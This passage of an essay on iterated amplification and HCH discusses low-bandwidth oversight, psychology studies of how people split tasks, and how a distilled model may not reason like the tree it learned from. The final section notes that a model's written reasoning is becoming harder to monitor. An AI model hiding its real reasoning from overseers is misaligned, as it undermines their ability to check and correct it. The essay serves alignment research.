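This reply answers only part of Dai's objection. A table is easier to repair than a theory, since the team can keep adding entries, but someone must first think of each mistake or see it happen. Mistakes in common entries could also do a lot of damage. If the entry for "Which is likelier, [1] or [2]?" is slightly wrong, it may affect nearly every answer the system gives, much like the old decision about C.

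Christiano described the same trade-off in the discussion of Dewey's essay. Designers have to work out every response in advance under MIRI's approach, whereas people can work out theirs during training. In return, the designers have more reason to believe their method will stay safe. The table is close to MIRI's end of this trade-off, and the hired worker is at the other end.

### A difference of degree

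A participant in the discussion of Saunders's first essay thought he had drawn the contrast too sharply. Even 15-minute tasks force people to make much of their reasoning explicit, and people often do so by choice. For example, many people multiply 17 by 24 by adding 17 × 20 to 17 × 4, which is no less human than knowing the answer at a glance.

The participant also found explicit reasoning easier to predict than intuition. They expected that when people judge an explicit method to be better than their own intuition, it usually is better by human values. They thought that if intuition kept producing better results however large the group became, this would be a serious problem for HCH with inputs of any size.

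Dai agreed that there is no sharp line, but he argued that the less each overseer sees, the less we can rely on our ordinary sense of what a large group of people can do. A person can also choose when to reason explicitly, whereas Christiano's workers may have to do so even when they think intuition would work better. Dai thought it was fair to call steps as small as those in meta-execution "not human like", and useful to say so to anyone who pictured a very large committee.

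After more thought, the participant moved towards Dai's position. They now expected the tasks to be "absolutely tiny" and to need an enormous amount of structure to connect them. To weigh uncertain outcomes, the system might have to create theories that people could barely understand, even with a very long explanation. This weakens the claim that explicit reasoning is easier to predict, because a person could check any one step in seconds without knowing what the whole process was doing.

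### How people split tasks

People split tasks too, so psychology can help show how far the workers' method differs from ordinary thought. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication. People must learn from few examples because their lives are short. They break problems into parts because they can't compute everything at once, and they need language and teaching because they can't copy what they know into another person's brain.

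People can work around such limits, as they do with the Rubik's cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. A giant lookup table could give the best move for each position, but a person can learn to solve the cube from a short booklet that sets subgoals, such as completing one layer before starting the next. This method usually takes many more moves than necessary, but a person can remember it. Alice's choice between her table and her manual is similar, except that the rules of the cube are completely known. The booklet's writer can therefore prove that it covers every position, while Alice can't prove that her manual covers all of human reasoning.

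Looking far ahead quickly becomes too much work for a person. If every step offers two choices, comparing all paths three steps long takes 8 × 3, or 24, additions, and comparing all paths six steps long takes 64 × 6, or 384. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* reports that people traded off how far ahead they looked against how often they updated their plans, as if they could do only a limited number of computations per step.

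Subgoals reduce the work of planning. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office but doesn't remember the way. If they know how to get there from a café they often visit, they only have to plan the walk to the café. In one of the paper's simulations, a search that spread out evenly from the start examined 49 squares of a grid before it found the goal, but only 26 with a well-chosen subgoal.

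Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested the idea on 806 people. Each participant learned one of 30 networks, each with eight places, by making 60 short journeys. During a journey they saw only the links from their current place, but the whole map appeared after every four journeys. The researchers then named a start and a destination and asked which place the participant would visit along the way.

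The theory that people split tasks to reduce the computation that planning requires predicted participants' answers better than two rival theories. A simpler measure, how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted them even better. But Correa and colleagues doubt that participants calculated this measure, because that requires finding the shortest routes between all the places.

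People therefore seem able to choose good places to split a task without doing the calculation that would identify those places, and researchers don't yet know how. This skill is tacit, like the translator's, and that is a particular problem for low-bandwidth oversight because Alice's team would have to put it in writing.

The evidence is limited because the researchers relied on what participants said about their subgoals, and these answers matched the routes they had taken earlier only slightly more often than chance (75.3% compared with 70.5% for one version of the question). The networks were also tiny. Eight places have 28 possible links, so the whole map can be described in at most 28 bits, which is close to Christiano's lower limit. The experiment therefore shows how people split a task they can take in as a whole, but a low-bandwidth worker never sees a large task that way.

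The best way to split a task also depends on who will carry it out. In another simulation by Correa and colleagues, a halfway subgoal helped two systematic search methods but slowed a random walker, because the walker would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. Low-bandwidth workers have very different limits from a person's, since they can have plenty of time and any number of colleagues but can hardly communicate. If people's subgoals suit people's limits, good subgoals for these workers may look strange to us.

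*A space of goals* discusses a mountaineering technique called "aiming off", which shows what a good split might look like for low-bandwidth workers. If a walker in fog heads straight for a bridge and misses it, they reach the river without knowing which way to turn. If they deliberately aim to the left of the bridge, they know to turn right at the river and follow the bank. Each stage requires very little information. But the walker planned the stages with a map, and low-bandwidth workers have to find such a plan when none of them can see the map.

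### A person and two kinds of tree

The table compares one person with the two kinds of tree when each works on a task too large for a single worker.

| | One person | High-bandwidth tree | Low-bandwidth tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each worker sees | Any part of the task, in as much detail as time allows | Up to a day's reading, including full reports from other workers | A few words or numbers, with pointers to the rest |
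| Where the knowledge sits | In memory and skill, much of it hard to put into words | In the workers' heads and in their reports | In explicit questions, rules and stored messages |
| How insight arises | By noticing a connection, often without knowing how | One worker notices it and explains it to others | Mostly through a search over many candidates |
| How errors are caught | Something seems wrong, and the person goes back to check | Another worker reads the same material or questions the report | Workers repeat or reword questions and run checks that someone thought to include |

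The high-bandwidth tree resembles a large organisation more than a single mind, but the people in it still think normally. Dewey's argument therefore applies reasonably well to it, at least within each worker's part of the task. In a low-bandwidth tree, the argument applies only as far as Alice's team can write human good sense into the questions. The low-bandwidth tree has the advantage when the danger is a persuasive argument, because a person whose common sense would reveal a problem can also be persuaded to ignore it.

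### The trained model may not reason like its tree

Nobody would run either tree for long, because distillation replaces it with a model that learns to give the same answers. This training doesn't determine how the model reaches them. Suppose a tree adds the whole numbers from 1 to n by splitting the list in half, finding the total of each half in the same way, and adding the two totals. A model trained on its answers may instead learn the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both methods give 5,050 for n = 100, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which one the model uses.

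The difference appears when the question changes. If someone asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, leaving out 50, the tree drops 50 from one of its lists and gets 5,000. A model that applies the shortcut without accounting for the exception still answers 5,050. Training on more varied questions would correct this mistake, but developers can't include every exception.

The same freedom may let the model recover lost performance by treating a task as a whole. In some ways, the finished system could then be more like a person than the tree that trained it is. It could also use shortcuts that neither a person nor the tree would use.

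Developers can open any message in a tree and see why a worker gave an answer, but a model that answers directly leaves no record of this kind. They could train it to write out the tree's steps, although it might still reach its answers some other way. Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if people had approved every question and answer in the tree, developers would still have to test whether the model answers sensibly on questions outside the tree.
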